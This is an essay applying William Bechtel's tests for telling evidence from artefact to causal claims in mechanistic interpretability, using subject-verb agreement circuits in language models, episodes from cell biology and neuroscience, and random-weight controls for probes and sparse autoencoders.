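# Bechtel's four tests for disputed evidence, applied to claims about what causes a neural network's behaviour

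## What it means to say that part of a network causes a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behaviour. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what a network does, and nobody has a plan of the result. Researchers therefore work somewhat like physiologists, recording what happens inside the network, removing or altering parts, and observing what changes. They then report that some part "encodes" information, "mediates" a behaviour or is "the circuit" for a task. These are claims about causes, and specialists often disagree about whether the evidence supports them.

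### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" more probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Subject–verb agreement like this is a convenient test case because the right answer is clear and a model cannot reliably find it by looking at the last noun. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced agreement through Pythia-1b, a small open model with 16 layers.

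The model first turns each token into a list of numbers (2,048 in Pythia-1b). Each layer then adds its output to these lists, and researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network computes while processing an input.

Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then adds in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. A head "attends to" a token when that token's weight is large. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time, passing the list through a bank of simple units called neurons (8,192 per layer in Pythia-1b) and adding the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the standard layer, with some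 rescaling left out, as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream entering the layer, and h″ is the stream leaving it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Because each part's contribution is a separate term in a sum, an experimenter can record it, delete it or swap it for another.

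In the cabinet sentence, the information that the subject is plural first appears at "keys". The model predicts the verb three tokens later, at "cabinet", so some part of the network has to carry that information there.

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "plural subject". A circuit is a small set of parts and connections that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. People use "feature" both for the item inside the network and for the thing in the world that it stands for (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*); here it means the item inside the network. Researchers use directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, though Yao and colleagues cite recent work in which circuits made of plain neurons were as compact as circuits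 made of more elaborate features.

### What each tool does to "are"

Yao and colleagues measure the effect of a tool by the agreement gap, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's, averaged over many sentences. Pythia-1b has a gap of 3.48, which corresponds to the right verb being about thirty times as probable as the wrong one. A gap of zero means the model has no preference, and a negative gap means it prefers the wrong verb.

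The least invasive tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information off the activations without changing anything in the network. To probe for grammatical number, a researcher collects the activations at thousands of nouns, labels each noun singular or plural, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the label. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues did this with BERT, an older model that fills in blanked-out words. Their probes removed nearly all uncertainty about a noun's number at each of BERT's twelve layers.

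Ablation tests whether a part causes a behaviour by removing the part's contribution, replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Yao and colleagues shortlisted neurons mainly with the scoring method from *RelP* (2025), which multiplies a neuron's activation by the output's sensitivity to it. They treated the scores only as hypotheses and pruned the list by hand to 18 neurons and one attention head. When they replaced the activations of these 19 parts with averages, the gap in log-probability between the right and wrong verbs fell by 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76, which left the right verb only about twice as probable as the wrong one.

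In activation patching, the experimenter copies an activation from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. Here the run that receives the activation would be on "The key to the cabinet". Patching the 19 parts from the sentence whose noun has the opposite number moved the gap from +3.48 to −2.29, so the model favoured the wrong verb by about ten to one. Changing the noun itself moves the gap to −3.48, a change of 6.96 units. The patch reproduced 5.77 of those units, or 83%.

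Steering means adding a chosen direction to a network's activations to shift its output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used patching to find an attention head in Google's Gemma 2B whose output separates singular from plural subjects along a single direction. They computed this direction from English sentences and tested it on Spanish ones. Adding a multiple of it to the head's output made the model predict a plural verb after a singular subject, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same, which is some evidence that steering did not simply disrupt the computation.

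Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are auxiliary networks that supply new units for analysis. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. A transcoder learns to approximate a computation, predicting an MLP's output from its input, also through a few active features. Applied to the cabinet sentence, either might yield a feature that is active on "keys" and inactive on "key", which the researcher could then ablate or steer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues assembled autoencoder features into a circuit for subject–verb agreement, with fewer than 250 nodes by Yao and colleagues' count. But these features belong to the auxiliary network, and only an intervention can provide evidence about whether the original network computes with anything like them.

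Researchers often grade a finished circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the whole network's output when they replace everything else in the network. Circuits seldom reproduce that output fully. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour.

### Four claims of rising strength

After experiments like these, a researcher could make any of four claims about a part of the network, each stronger than the last. A claim of readability is that the information can be read from the part. A claim of effect is that changing the part changes the output. A claim of use is that the network relies on the part when it processes ordinary inputs and nobody intervenes. A claim about the algorithm is that the part works by a particular procedure.

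A probe can read information from a network's activations even where the network does not use it, as seems to happen in BERT. Lasri and colleagues erased number from the noun's activations by finding the direction their probe relied on, removing it, training a new probe, and repeating until no linear probe could recover the number. Erasure at the noun damaged verb agreement in the first eight layers and did no harm after that, although a probe could read the number almost perfectly from the unedited activations in all twelve. It seems that by the later layers the information has already moved towards the verb, and the model no longer uses what remains at the noun for agreement.

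It is also a mistake to infer what an attention head controls from where it attends. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has four heads that consistently attend from a verb to its subject, which suggests that the model uses them to keep track of subjects. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested this with sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. They scored the model's preference on a scale where 1 means it continues as if the flower were the only noun and 0 as if the bed were. Unaltered, GPT-2 averaged 0.94. Forcing all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun lowered the average to 0.72, but if the heads controlled the preference, it should have fallen below 0.5. Four heads picked at random had a larger effect in about 12% of resampled comparisons, which is too often to conclude that the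 original four have a special role, although a second measure, over all possible next words, did support that conclusion.

This result comes from one small model and 48 sentences, and it does not show that heads never matter. In Pythia-1b, ablating a single head removes 67% of the agreement gap. But Yao and colleagues picked that head by the effect of intervening on it, whereas earlier researchers had picked the GPT-2 heads by their attention patterns.

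The inference from an intervention's effect to what the network normally uses is harder to see, and it causes more of the problems. Every intervention puts the network into a state that the experimenter chose. An average of singular and plural activations may never occur on real text, and a steering coefficient is whatever size turned out to work. Pushing a clock's hands round with a finger does not show what normally drives them. Similarly, a direction that flips "is" to "are" may not be part of the natural mechanism, which is the computation the network performs on ordinary inputs without intervention. Patching can even produce the right answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

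A network may use a part even if ablating it changes nothing, because another part may carry the same information and make up for the loss. A large effect can also reveal little about what a part does. Yao and colleagues left the first layer's MLP at the subject out of their analysis because ablating it broke the model's output altogether. They suggest that this MLP may construct the number feature, which is plausible, but many other roles would also explain such general damage.

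*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) takes from Harding a demanding standard for showing that a network uses a piece of information. Erasing the information should make performance worse, and where the network has gone wrong, shifting the activation towards the correct value should make performance better. An experiment on agreement met the second requirement by raising a model's accuracy on sentences it had been getting wrong. Testing on ordinary text also strengthens a causal claim. Yao and colleagues found their circuit on template sentences, then tried it on 80 examples from Wikipedia, where ablation removed 73% of the gap and patching achieved 82% of the full swing. This is decent evidence that the circuit's 19 parts matter beyond the templates. Yao and colleagues still do not call them the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry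 grammatical number, and the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb.

A claim about the algorithm has to specify what the parts do. In Yao and colleagues' account, ten neurons at the subject detect plurals. They are strongly active on plural nouns, and no more active on singular nouns than on words that are not nouns. The attention head carries the result to the final position, where eight more neurons adjust the verb, some favouring the correct form and some opposing it. The head uses only one of the 256 directions in its output to carry this result. Patching that direction alone had about the same effect as patching the whole head, and patching the other 255 had almost none.

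This claim is much more specific than "these parts matter", and it can be wrong in more ways. A network that flags plurals and treats singular as the default would produce the same verbs as one that flags both, so we can't tell them apart from the verbs alone. Stable behaviour also doesn't imply a stable mechanism. Early in training, when Pythia-1b already got 99% of the test pairs right, two heads in its sixteenth and last layer carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By the end of training, a different head in the fourteenth layer had taken over, and accuracy was 95%.

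### Where the disputes come from

Many of the field's disputes begin when researchers describe evidence for a weaker claim as if it supported a stronger one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort these claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observing, intervening, and asking what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If activations in a layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. Researchers who alter those activations and find that the model refuses more or less often have shown an effect on the prompts they tried, which is not enough to establish that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

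Joshi and colleagues also tried to count how often researchers describe results in stronger language than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and had language models label the kind of evidence and the strength of the language. The language was too strong for the evidence in 53.5% of cases. The most common mismatch was a patching result described with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure drops to 47% if phrases that may be mere convention don't count as too strong, and the labelling models agreed with one another only moderately, so the study can't support an estimate more precise than "about half". The figure measures phrasing, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether the findings are true.

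Better phrasing doesn't solve the whole problem, because people often want the stronger claim. Someone who hopes to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs needs to know what the network does when nobody is intervening, but the only tools for finding out either observe from outside or interfere. Two groups can therefore accept every measurement, agree that patching a certain head flips the verb, and still disagree about whether the head belongs to the natural mechanism or the result is an artefact, something produced by the method of study and not by the thing studied. Biologists have repeatedly had this argument about new instruments, and in 1990 the philosopher William Bechtel described what they look at in such disputes. Researchers studying neural networks also need to know what could settle a disagreement about the meaning of measurements they all accept.

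## Bechtel's account of how biologists tell evidence from artefact

Most philosophy of science is about how evidence bears on theories. William Bechtel, a philosopher who has written about cell biology, brain research and neural networks, was interested in an earlier stage, when scientists are still deciding whether something counts as evidence. In *Scientific Evidence* (1990), he pointed out that at any given time, researchers agree on how to use many of their instruments and don't question them further. He called these instruments black boxes, a term he borrowed from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Researchers argue about an instrument earlier, while it is new, and their arguments are usually about artefacts.

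In *Deciding on the Data* (1995), Bechtel defined an artefact as data that are so much the product of the procedure that nobody can treat them as information about the underlying phenomenon. This is a matter of degree, because every laboratory result is partly a product of the procedure. Biologists kill, stain and slice cells, and still learn about living ones. Likewise, a patching experiment can be informative even though the experimenter put the network into a state it would not have reached by itself. A critic who calls the result an artefact has to argue that it reflects that state and reveals little about ordinary processing.

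### Instruments in use before anyone understands them

Early electron microscopes needed a vacuum, so biologists had to fix cells with chemicals such as osmium tetroxide and cut them into extremely thin slices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012) describes. Any of these steps could create a structure that no living cell contains. George Palade, a cell biologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, called this "the perennial and arduous question of artifact versus reality". According to *Ribosomes or the particles of Palade*, when he noticed small particles, now called ribosomes, in the cytoplasm (the material around a cell's nucleus), he confirmed them with two different fixatives.

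In *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Bechtel explains why trying to work out exactly what the instrument does to the specimen seldom settles such worries. Evidence about the instrument would also need checking, and there is usually little of it, because scientists rely on new techniques well before they have a theory of how they work. The silver stain that Camillo Golgi introduced in the nineteenth century is useful because it colours only a few of the neurons in a piece of tissue, but a hundred years later nobody knew why it stains those few. Brain scanners that track blood flow are a newer example. When Bechtel wrote, nobody knew how active neurons draw more blood, but most researchers were not much troubled, because the scans had given many definite results that fitted into models of cognition.

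Researchers therefore judge a new technique mainly by looking at what it produces, an answer that Bechtel himself called somewhat surprising.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over biologists because they know exactly which numbers change when they patch an activation and can follow every later step of the arithmetic. But this doesn't tell them whether the network's response to the altered state resembles its behaviour on ordinary text, so they too have to work out whether a result is evidence or an artefact.

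### Four factors, later three

In the 1990 paper Bechtel listed four factors that biologists use to settle controversies about procedures and the reliability of evidence:

- clarity of the data
- replication by others
- consistency with results from alternative methods
- consistency with plausible theories of the mechanism.

In his later papers, Bechtel combines clarity and replication into a single test, leaving three. In the cognitive neuroscience paper, he asks whether a technique gives repeatable, well-defined results with a definite pattern, whether these agree with the results of other techniques, and whether they fit theories that scientists find plausible. He cites his 1995 and 2000 papers for this version.

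The 1990 list requires replication by *others*, but one laboratory that can produce its pattern on demand meets the later requirement, even if the pattern comes from an oddity of that laboratory's chemicals or from its habits in choosing which pictures to publish. The merger also hides the fact that a result can be repeatable without being clear. In biology the two tend to go together, since a blurred result rarely comes out the same way twice. With a neural network, however, anyone who has the same model, inputs and code can reproduce a vague result to the last decimal place, so the longer list suits networks better.

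Neither list includes a rule for weighing the factors against each other. In the later paper, however, Bechtel calls a definite pattern and a coherent theory "especially important" and gives agreement between methods a smaller role. Two disputes in 1950s cell biology, the period from which he drew his early examples, give that ranking mixed support.

### Mitochondria: folds or partitions

Mitochondria are the compartments in which animal and plant cells carry out respiration. In 1952 and 1953 Palade and Fritiof Sjöstrand published the first high-resolution electron micrographs of their interiors. Both men fixed animal tissue with osmium, cut it into thin sections and saw membranes crossing the inside, but they disagreed about what these were. Palade at first described a single surrounding membrane, folded inwards to form ridges, which he named cristae. Sjöstrand described a double surrounding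 membrane and, inside it, further double membranes that partitioned the interior. He called these septa. Lars Ernster and Gottfried Schatz recount the disagreement in a chapter of Gall, Porter and Siekevitz's *Discovery in Cell Biology* (1981).

Replication soon settled part of this. Palade confirmed that the surrounding membrane was double and concluded that the cristae were folds of its inner layer.

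The question of whether the internal membranes were folds or partitions lasted longer, and clear pictures could not settle it. In many of them the membranes had no visible connection to the wall, which seemed to count against Palade's view that they were folds. Whittaker then suggested that each fold might join the wall only through a narrow opening. Most thin slices through such a fold would miss the opening and show a membrane that seems to float free, just as a lengthwise cut through a bottle misses the neck unless it passes near the middle. The same photograph was therefore compatible with both accounts. Causey and Hoffman, in *Cytoplasmic Synthesis in Nerve Cells*, sided with Palade because they saw cristae first appear as infoldings around the edges of large vesicles, but they described their evidence on the connection to the inner layer as "not critical".

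Reasoning about mechanism helped Palade, though less than one might think. Tissues that respire heavily, such as heart muscle and insect flight muscle, have mitochondria packed with cristae, which makes sense if the membranes provide a working surface for respiration. But partitions would provide surface too. A better clue came from tissues such as the adrenal cortex, where the internal membranes are finger-like tubes, which add surface but cannot divide a chamber in two.

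By 1981 biologists had widely accepted Palade's description, and later instruments have confirmed it much more directly. The openings that Whittaker guessed at are about 25 nanometres across in heart and liver cells, according to *Structure and function of mitochondrial membrane protein complexes*. Three-dimensional reconstructions in *An interactive deep learning-based approach reveals mitochondrial cristae topologies* (2023) showed no complete partitions in 135 normal mitochondria. They showed four among 324 mitochondria from cells with reduced levels of a protein called OPA1, so partitions can form, but they are not the normal arrangement.

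### The Golgi apparatus: one structure or many stains

Biologists disputed whether the Golgi apparatus existed. Golgi had used his silver method to reveal a network inside nerve cells, and other biologists then found something similar in other cells with silver or osmium. The stains were difficult to use and their results varied. They showed a network around the nucleus in neurons and a ring in some gland cells. Believers held that the metals were marking one structure whose shape differed between cell types, while sceptics held that the metals were settling on different things in different cells. In 1949 Palade and Albert Claude concluded that the apparatus consisted of myelin figures, the layered whorls that certain fats form in water.

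Palade later changed his mind, and he and Marilyn Farquhar wrote a history of the episode for the volume that Gall and colleagues edited. Farquhar and Palade give most of the credit for ending the dispute to Dalton and Felix, who published electron microscope studies in 1954. These studies found that the apparatus had several distinct components (flat layers, small vesicles and larger vacuoles), whose amounts and arrangement varied from one cell type to another. This variation explained why the old stains had given such different pictures. Dalton and Felix also showed that metallic osmium collected in the flat layers. This linked the structure seen under the electron microscope to the one seen with the old stain, so decades of disputed observations could now count as observations of the same thing. Farquhar and Palade report that even the most sceptical were convinced by 1963.

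Clarity mattered here, since the electron microscope revealed definite parts where the light microscope had shown a dark smear. But the osmium result showed agreement between methods, and without it a sceptic could have accepted the layers and still dismissed everything earlier microscopists had reported. A plausible mechanism can't have contributed much, because hardly anyone knew what the apparatus did. Until the mid-1960s biologists could only note that it lay close to newly forming secretion granules. Most of its known functions were discovered between 1964 and 1973, after the sceptics had accepted that the apparatus was real. On this evidence Bechtel later ranks agreement too low, at least for this dispute.

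The agreement was also less independent than it sounds. *Golgi apparatus analyzed by cryo-electron microscopy* notes that routine electron microscopy, like the older methods, makes membranes visible by depositing heavy metals on them. Researchers tried a different kind of check by breaking cells open and separating their parts in a centrifuge. The first attempt, also in 1954, produced another artefact. The material appeared to contain DNA because carbohydrates in it had interfered with the chemical test. Researchers later found an enzyme that seemed to occur only in Golgi membranes, which let them measure how well they had isolated the apparatus without relying on its appearance.

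### Damaging the brain

Bechtel later wrote about techniques for studying the brain that have close counterparts in interpretability. A lesion is localised damage, and a scientist who infers a brain region's function from what a patient can no longer do reasons much like a researcher who ablates an attention head.

In the early nineteenth century the physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud argued from his patients that speech depends on the frontal lobes. Others reported patients who spoke normally despite frontal damage, and patients who could not speak but had no such damage. According to Bechtel, scientists rejected Bouillaud's claim as an artefact because the cases did not show even a reliable pattern. Then in April 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca met LeBorgne, a patient who had lost his speech some twenty years earlier and could say little except "tan". LeBorgne had since lost feeling and movement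 on his right side, and within a week of the meeting he died from a gangrenous leg. Broca's autopsy revealed a massive lesion centred on the left frontal lobe. The damage had spread over the years, so Broca had to argue at length about where it began, when LeBorgne had lost only his speech.

Broca had concluded that the region was the seat of articulate speech. Further patients gave him the pattern that Bouillaud had lacked, although exceptions kept turning up. The claim also became more plausible because the region lies close to areas that control the movements of speaking. Neuroscientists still accept that the region does something connected with language, but they have repeatedly revised their accounts of what it does and have found that many other regions are involved in language too. So the evidence wasn't an artefact, but Broca's interpretation of it was much too simple. Similarly,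 a circuit in a neural network can have a genuine effect on the output even if researchers are wrong about the job it does.

The psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated the gap with a radio. If you remove a transistor, the radio may start to hum, but that doesn't mean the transistor was a hum suppressor. The hum is what the remaining parts do without it. To find out what the transistor contributed, you have to work out how an intact radio turns a signal into sound, and which simpler operations that requires. Radio engineers already know these operations, but neuroscientists and people who study trained networks have to guess at theirs. A lesion can also stop an operation in another region by cutting off the inputs or feedback that region needs, and researchers can't distinguish this from destroying the region responsible using lesion experiments alone. Yao and colleagues met a similar ambiguity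 in Pythia-1b, whose output collapsed when they ablated the first layer's MLP at the subject.

In one respect, ablating part of a network gives clearer evidence than a brain injury does. Brains reorganise after an injury, and a patient who recovers an ability casts doubt on the claim that the lost tissue was necessary for it. An ablation leaves the network's other learned weights unchanged. Other parts may still compensate immediately, but the network does not retrain between the damage and the test.

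A favourite way for neuropsychologists to strengthen an inference from damage is to look for a double dissociation. If damage in one place impairs reading aloud but not face recognition, the reason may only be that reading is harder and suffers first. That explanation fails if damage somewhere else impairs face recognition but not reading, and many researchers take the two findings together as compelling evidence that the brain carries out the two activities separately. In a footnote, Bechtel cites work on artificial neural networks that undermines this inference, including a 1991 study by Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice. Researchers damaged a single network in different ways and obtained double dissociations, although they knew that it had no separate subsystems for the two tasks. One of the pairs of tasks at issue was pronouncing words by rule and looking up their pronunciations in a mental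 dictionary.

In this kind of system, different parts can matter for different tasks without forming two separate circuits. This is relevant to interpretability because the natural way to argue that a model has two circuits is to find that one set of heads matters for one task and another set for a second task.

### Recording from single cells

Recording, which corresponds to reading a network's activations, leaves the system closer to its normal state. In 1925 Edgar Adrian, a physiologist at Cambridge, recorded signals from a nerve in a suspended frog's leg that were so irregular he suspected his equipment. The signals stopped when he laid the leg flat, which suggested that the nerve was responding to the stretch of the hanging muscle. Adrian inferred that the small oscillations in his recordings were nerve impulses, some perhaps from single fibres, and he set out to record from just one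 fibre. He and Yngve Zotterman cut away the muscle until only one sensory ending was left, and the recording then showed separate impulses, all of the same size. Heavier weights on the muscle made the impulses more frequent. Simplifying the preparation had made an unclear result clear, and the result also suggested a mechanism, in which a nerve signals intensity by its rate of firing.

Bechtel uses David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex as his example of a surprising result that scientists accepted quickly. Earlier work had shown that cells in the eye respond to spots of light, so Hubel and Wiesel tested cells in the cortex with spots and found no clear pattern. Then a slide stuck in the projector and cast a bar of light, and a cell responded strongly. They went on to find what they called simple cells, which respond to a bar at a particular angle and place, and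 complex cells, which respond to a bar at a particular angle anywhere within a wider area.

Bechtel thinks three things made this convincing. The results were very regular, and even the cells that responded best to different angles were arranged in an orderly way across the cortex. Single-cell recordings also confirmed the map of the visual field that earlier scientists had worked out from lesions. And Hubel and Wiesel proposed a mechanism in which a simple cell could detect a bar by combining signals from cells that detect spots along a line, and a complex cell could combine signals from several simple cells. However, the agreement with lesion studies covered only the map, and nothing in the older work confirmed that cells respond to bars.

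Recording has its own weaknesses, and most of them also apply to networks. It shows what a cell responds to but not what the cell contributes to later processing. It also depends on trying the right stimulus, as the stuck slide shows, and some cells further along the visual pathway turned out to respond most strongly to shapes that nobody would naturally have thought to test. Bechtel also mentions that the meaningful unit may be a pattern spread over many cells. Interpretability researchers use a similar idea when they look for directions in the activations instead of single neurons.

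### How far agreement between methods can help

Bechtel gives two reasons for doubting that agreement between techniques plays as large a part in judging evidence as textbook accounts of scientific method tend to suggest. First, scientists want a new instrument mainly to detect things that no other instrument can, and older methods cannot check those findings. Agreement on what both can detect is therefore a minimal check. Second, comparing two techniques takes a good deal of inference, and researchers often adjust the new one until its results match those of the old. Bechtel regards this as calibration. This is sensible, but a match produced by tuning one method to fit another is not independent evidence for either.

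His main example of a finding vulnerable in this way comes from brain scanning. In 1994 Endel Tulving and colleagues measured blood flow during two kinds of task. In one, people decided whether a word contained the letter "a" or whether it named a living thing, and they later remembered more of the words after the second kind of decision. In the other, they listened to sentences, some of which they had heard the day before. The researchers subtracted one scan from another to isolate the activity specific to storing or retrieving a memory, and concluded that the left prefrontal cortex is more involved in storing memories of events and the right in retrieving them. The results were clear and other groups could replicate them. But there was little evidence that damage to those areas impaired either process, and nobody had a detailed account of what the areas were doing. Critics called the finding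 an artefact, and Bechtel thought it was too soon to say whether they were right.

The subtraction caused part of the trouble, because it removes whatever is active in both conditions. Before subtraction, the retrieval task had activated the left side as well. The choice of materials also contributed. When other researchers replaced the words with pictures or unfamiliar faces, storing them activated the right side. Patching between "key" and "keys" has the same limitation as the subtraction, because it misses any part that does identical work on both sentences, even if that part is necessary.

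Bechtel's first reason holds only where a technique is applied entirely to new cases. Often a new method applies to both familiar and new cases, and success on the familiar ones gives some reason to trust it on the new ones, as with Dalton and Felix's osmium result.

### Whether the tests justify belief

Bechtel presents his factors as a description of what scientists appeal to, which leaves open whether they are right to do so. The best-known reason for doubt is what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenters' regress. To know whether a result is correct, scientists need to know whether the apparatus works properly, but to know that, they need to know whether its results are correct. This does no harm when the phenomenon is familiar, because everyone knows what the apparatus should show. But when nobody knows whether the phenomenon exists, scientists seem to have no independent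 way to check either the result or the apparatus. Collins concludes that they settle such disputes by negotiation, influenced by careers and interests, rather than by applying standards of evidence.

His main case is the early search for gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but six other experiments found nothing. Collins argued that the six did not count as proper replications, and that feeding an artificial signal into a detector gives no independent reason to trust it. The philosopher Allan Franklin disagrees, and *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote, sets out his reply. Weber's critics injected pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them. Weber could not find such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. The critics also exchanged data and programs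 with one another, ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data in case their own method was hiding the effect, and searched for pulses longer than expected. Weber had admitted a programming error that created false coincidences between his two detectors, and had reported coincidences in data recorded four hours apart.

Franklin grants that physicists had no formal rule for how many such failings are too many, but he maintains that their judgement was reasonable, and he is persuasive on this case. Collins is right that an injected pulse might not resemble a real wave. But the critics also looked for other kinds of signal, and a false coincidence from a programming error is a fault whether or not gravitational waves exist. The regress arises only if the sole way to assess an apparatus is by its result on the disputed question, and here physicists had several other ways.

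Bechtel's factors still look vulnerable because they focus on the results themselves. Franklin considers this legitimate in some circumstances. Galileo's telescope might well have produced spurious spots of light near Jupiter, but a faulty lens is very unlikely to produce spots that undergo eclipses and obey Kepler's law relating the size of an orbit to its period. The pattern is evidence because no plausible malfunction would produce it. This argument justifies relying on clarity, but it fails wherever the method could have produced the pattern.

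Agreement between methods is another way out of the circle. The philosopher Sylvia Culp argues that if techniques relying on different processes and assumptions give the same result, this supports both the result and the techniques. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jacob Stegenga objects that different techniques often disagree, and that when they agree it is hard to tell whether they are independent. Collins's worry applies most to the factor of fit with a plausible mechanism, since scientists may find a mechanism plausible partly because of the disputed results.

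Bechtel's own defence is to compare instruments with eyesight. In *Creating New Instruments and Research Techniques for Discovering Cell Mechanisms* (2005), he describes a drawing of two surfaces that look different in shape but are identical when measured. He treats the illusion as an artefact of the visual system. Creath and Maienschein, in *Biology and Epistemology* (2000), summarise the wider argument that people have the same grounds for doubting ordinary perception as for doubting a microscope, and deal with both by looking for consistency and for support from other sources. The comparison shows that anyone who rejects these checks in the laboratory will have trouble trusting their eyes, but not that the checks work equally well everywhere. People have had long practice with eyesight and can usually measure the object they are looking at, whereas users of a new instrument may have no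 comparable way to check what it shows.

Franklin says that no single one of his strategies, and no fixed combination of them, guarantees a correct result, and the same holds for Bechtel's factors. Each protects against some errors but not others. Replication by another laboratory can expose a contaminated sample or a careless analysis, but if every laboratory uses the same fixative and the fixative damages membranes, they will all get the same clear picture of the damage. Biologists seem to have spent about twenty years studying one such product of fixation, the mesosome, as if it were a part of bacterial cells.

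## Clarity of the data

Every intervention on a neural network returns an exact number, so even a weak result can look clear, whereas a blurred micrograph is visibly blurred. For a network, the nearest equivalent to Bechtel's definite pattern is an effect that is large in absolute terms, larger than the same method finds where there is nothing to find, and stable when the experimenter changes the metric or the value that replaces a removed activation.

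Size is the easiest of these to check. When Yao and colleagues ablated their 19 parts of Pythia-1b, the agreement gap fell by 78%, which is hard to dismiss as a fluctuation. But an average can hide variation. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that the same steering intervention can work on some inputs and fail or have unintended consequences on others.

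An effect's size also means little without a comparison. The effect of GPT-2's four "subject" heads looked less impressive after Timkey and Linzen compared it with the effect of randomly chosen heads.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The scanner had measured so many spots that some would match by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

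*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for a similar control in interpretability. The researcher takes a network with the same architecture, replaces its trained weights with random ones, and runs the whole method again. If the method still "finds" sentiment or a map of the world, the original finding is not evidence that the network learned any such thing. Repeating this with B random networks gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if training had made no difference:

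p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the control need not be expensive.

The control considerably changed the conclusions about probes. One experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes trained on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did better than those trained on the random copies only in the middle layers.

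Even in a random network, each word has its own list of numbers, and random layers scramble these lists without destroying them. A probe can therefore learn that "dreadful" goes with bad reviews even though the network has learned nothing. So the other layers of BERT may well contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was available from the words themselves, and only what the trained network adds can be credited to training.

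Training did add something in a third experiment, in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token, and only their later layers were random. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. This is strong evidence that training added spatial information, though far less of it than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

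Attribution methods score each part of an input by its importance to the output, and some had failed a control of this kind years earlier. For an image classifier, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights and found that some of the maps still looked plausible. A map that outlines a bird may reflect only the edges in the photograph, but people are inclined to accept it because they would have looked at the bird themselves.

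### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders produce feature dictionaries too large for people to label, so researchers usually automate the labelling. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. The same or another model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether this score depends on the network having learned anything.

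They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. For some versions they redrew every weight, preserving the average and spread of each weight matrix. For others they redrew all the weights except the trained embeddings. They also used the models from before training. As a negative control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word. They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

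In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Suppose a word's activation x is a sum of a few items from a long list. Then x = Dz, where the columns of D are the items and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The items have changed, but z is as sparse as before, and an autoencoder can still find it. Real networks also contain steps other than matrix multiplication, and in toy experiments random networks seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

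One simple measurement did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features there stand for more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, because most features responded to only one token or a few. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and gets an excellent score, but finding it reveals little about the network.

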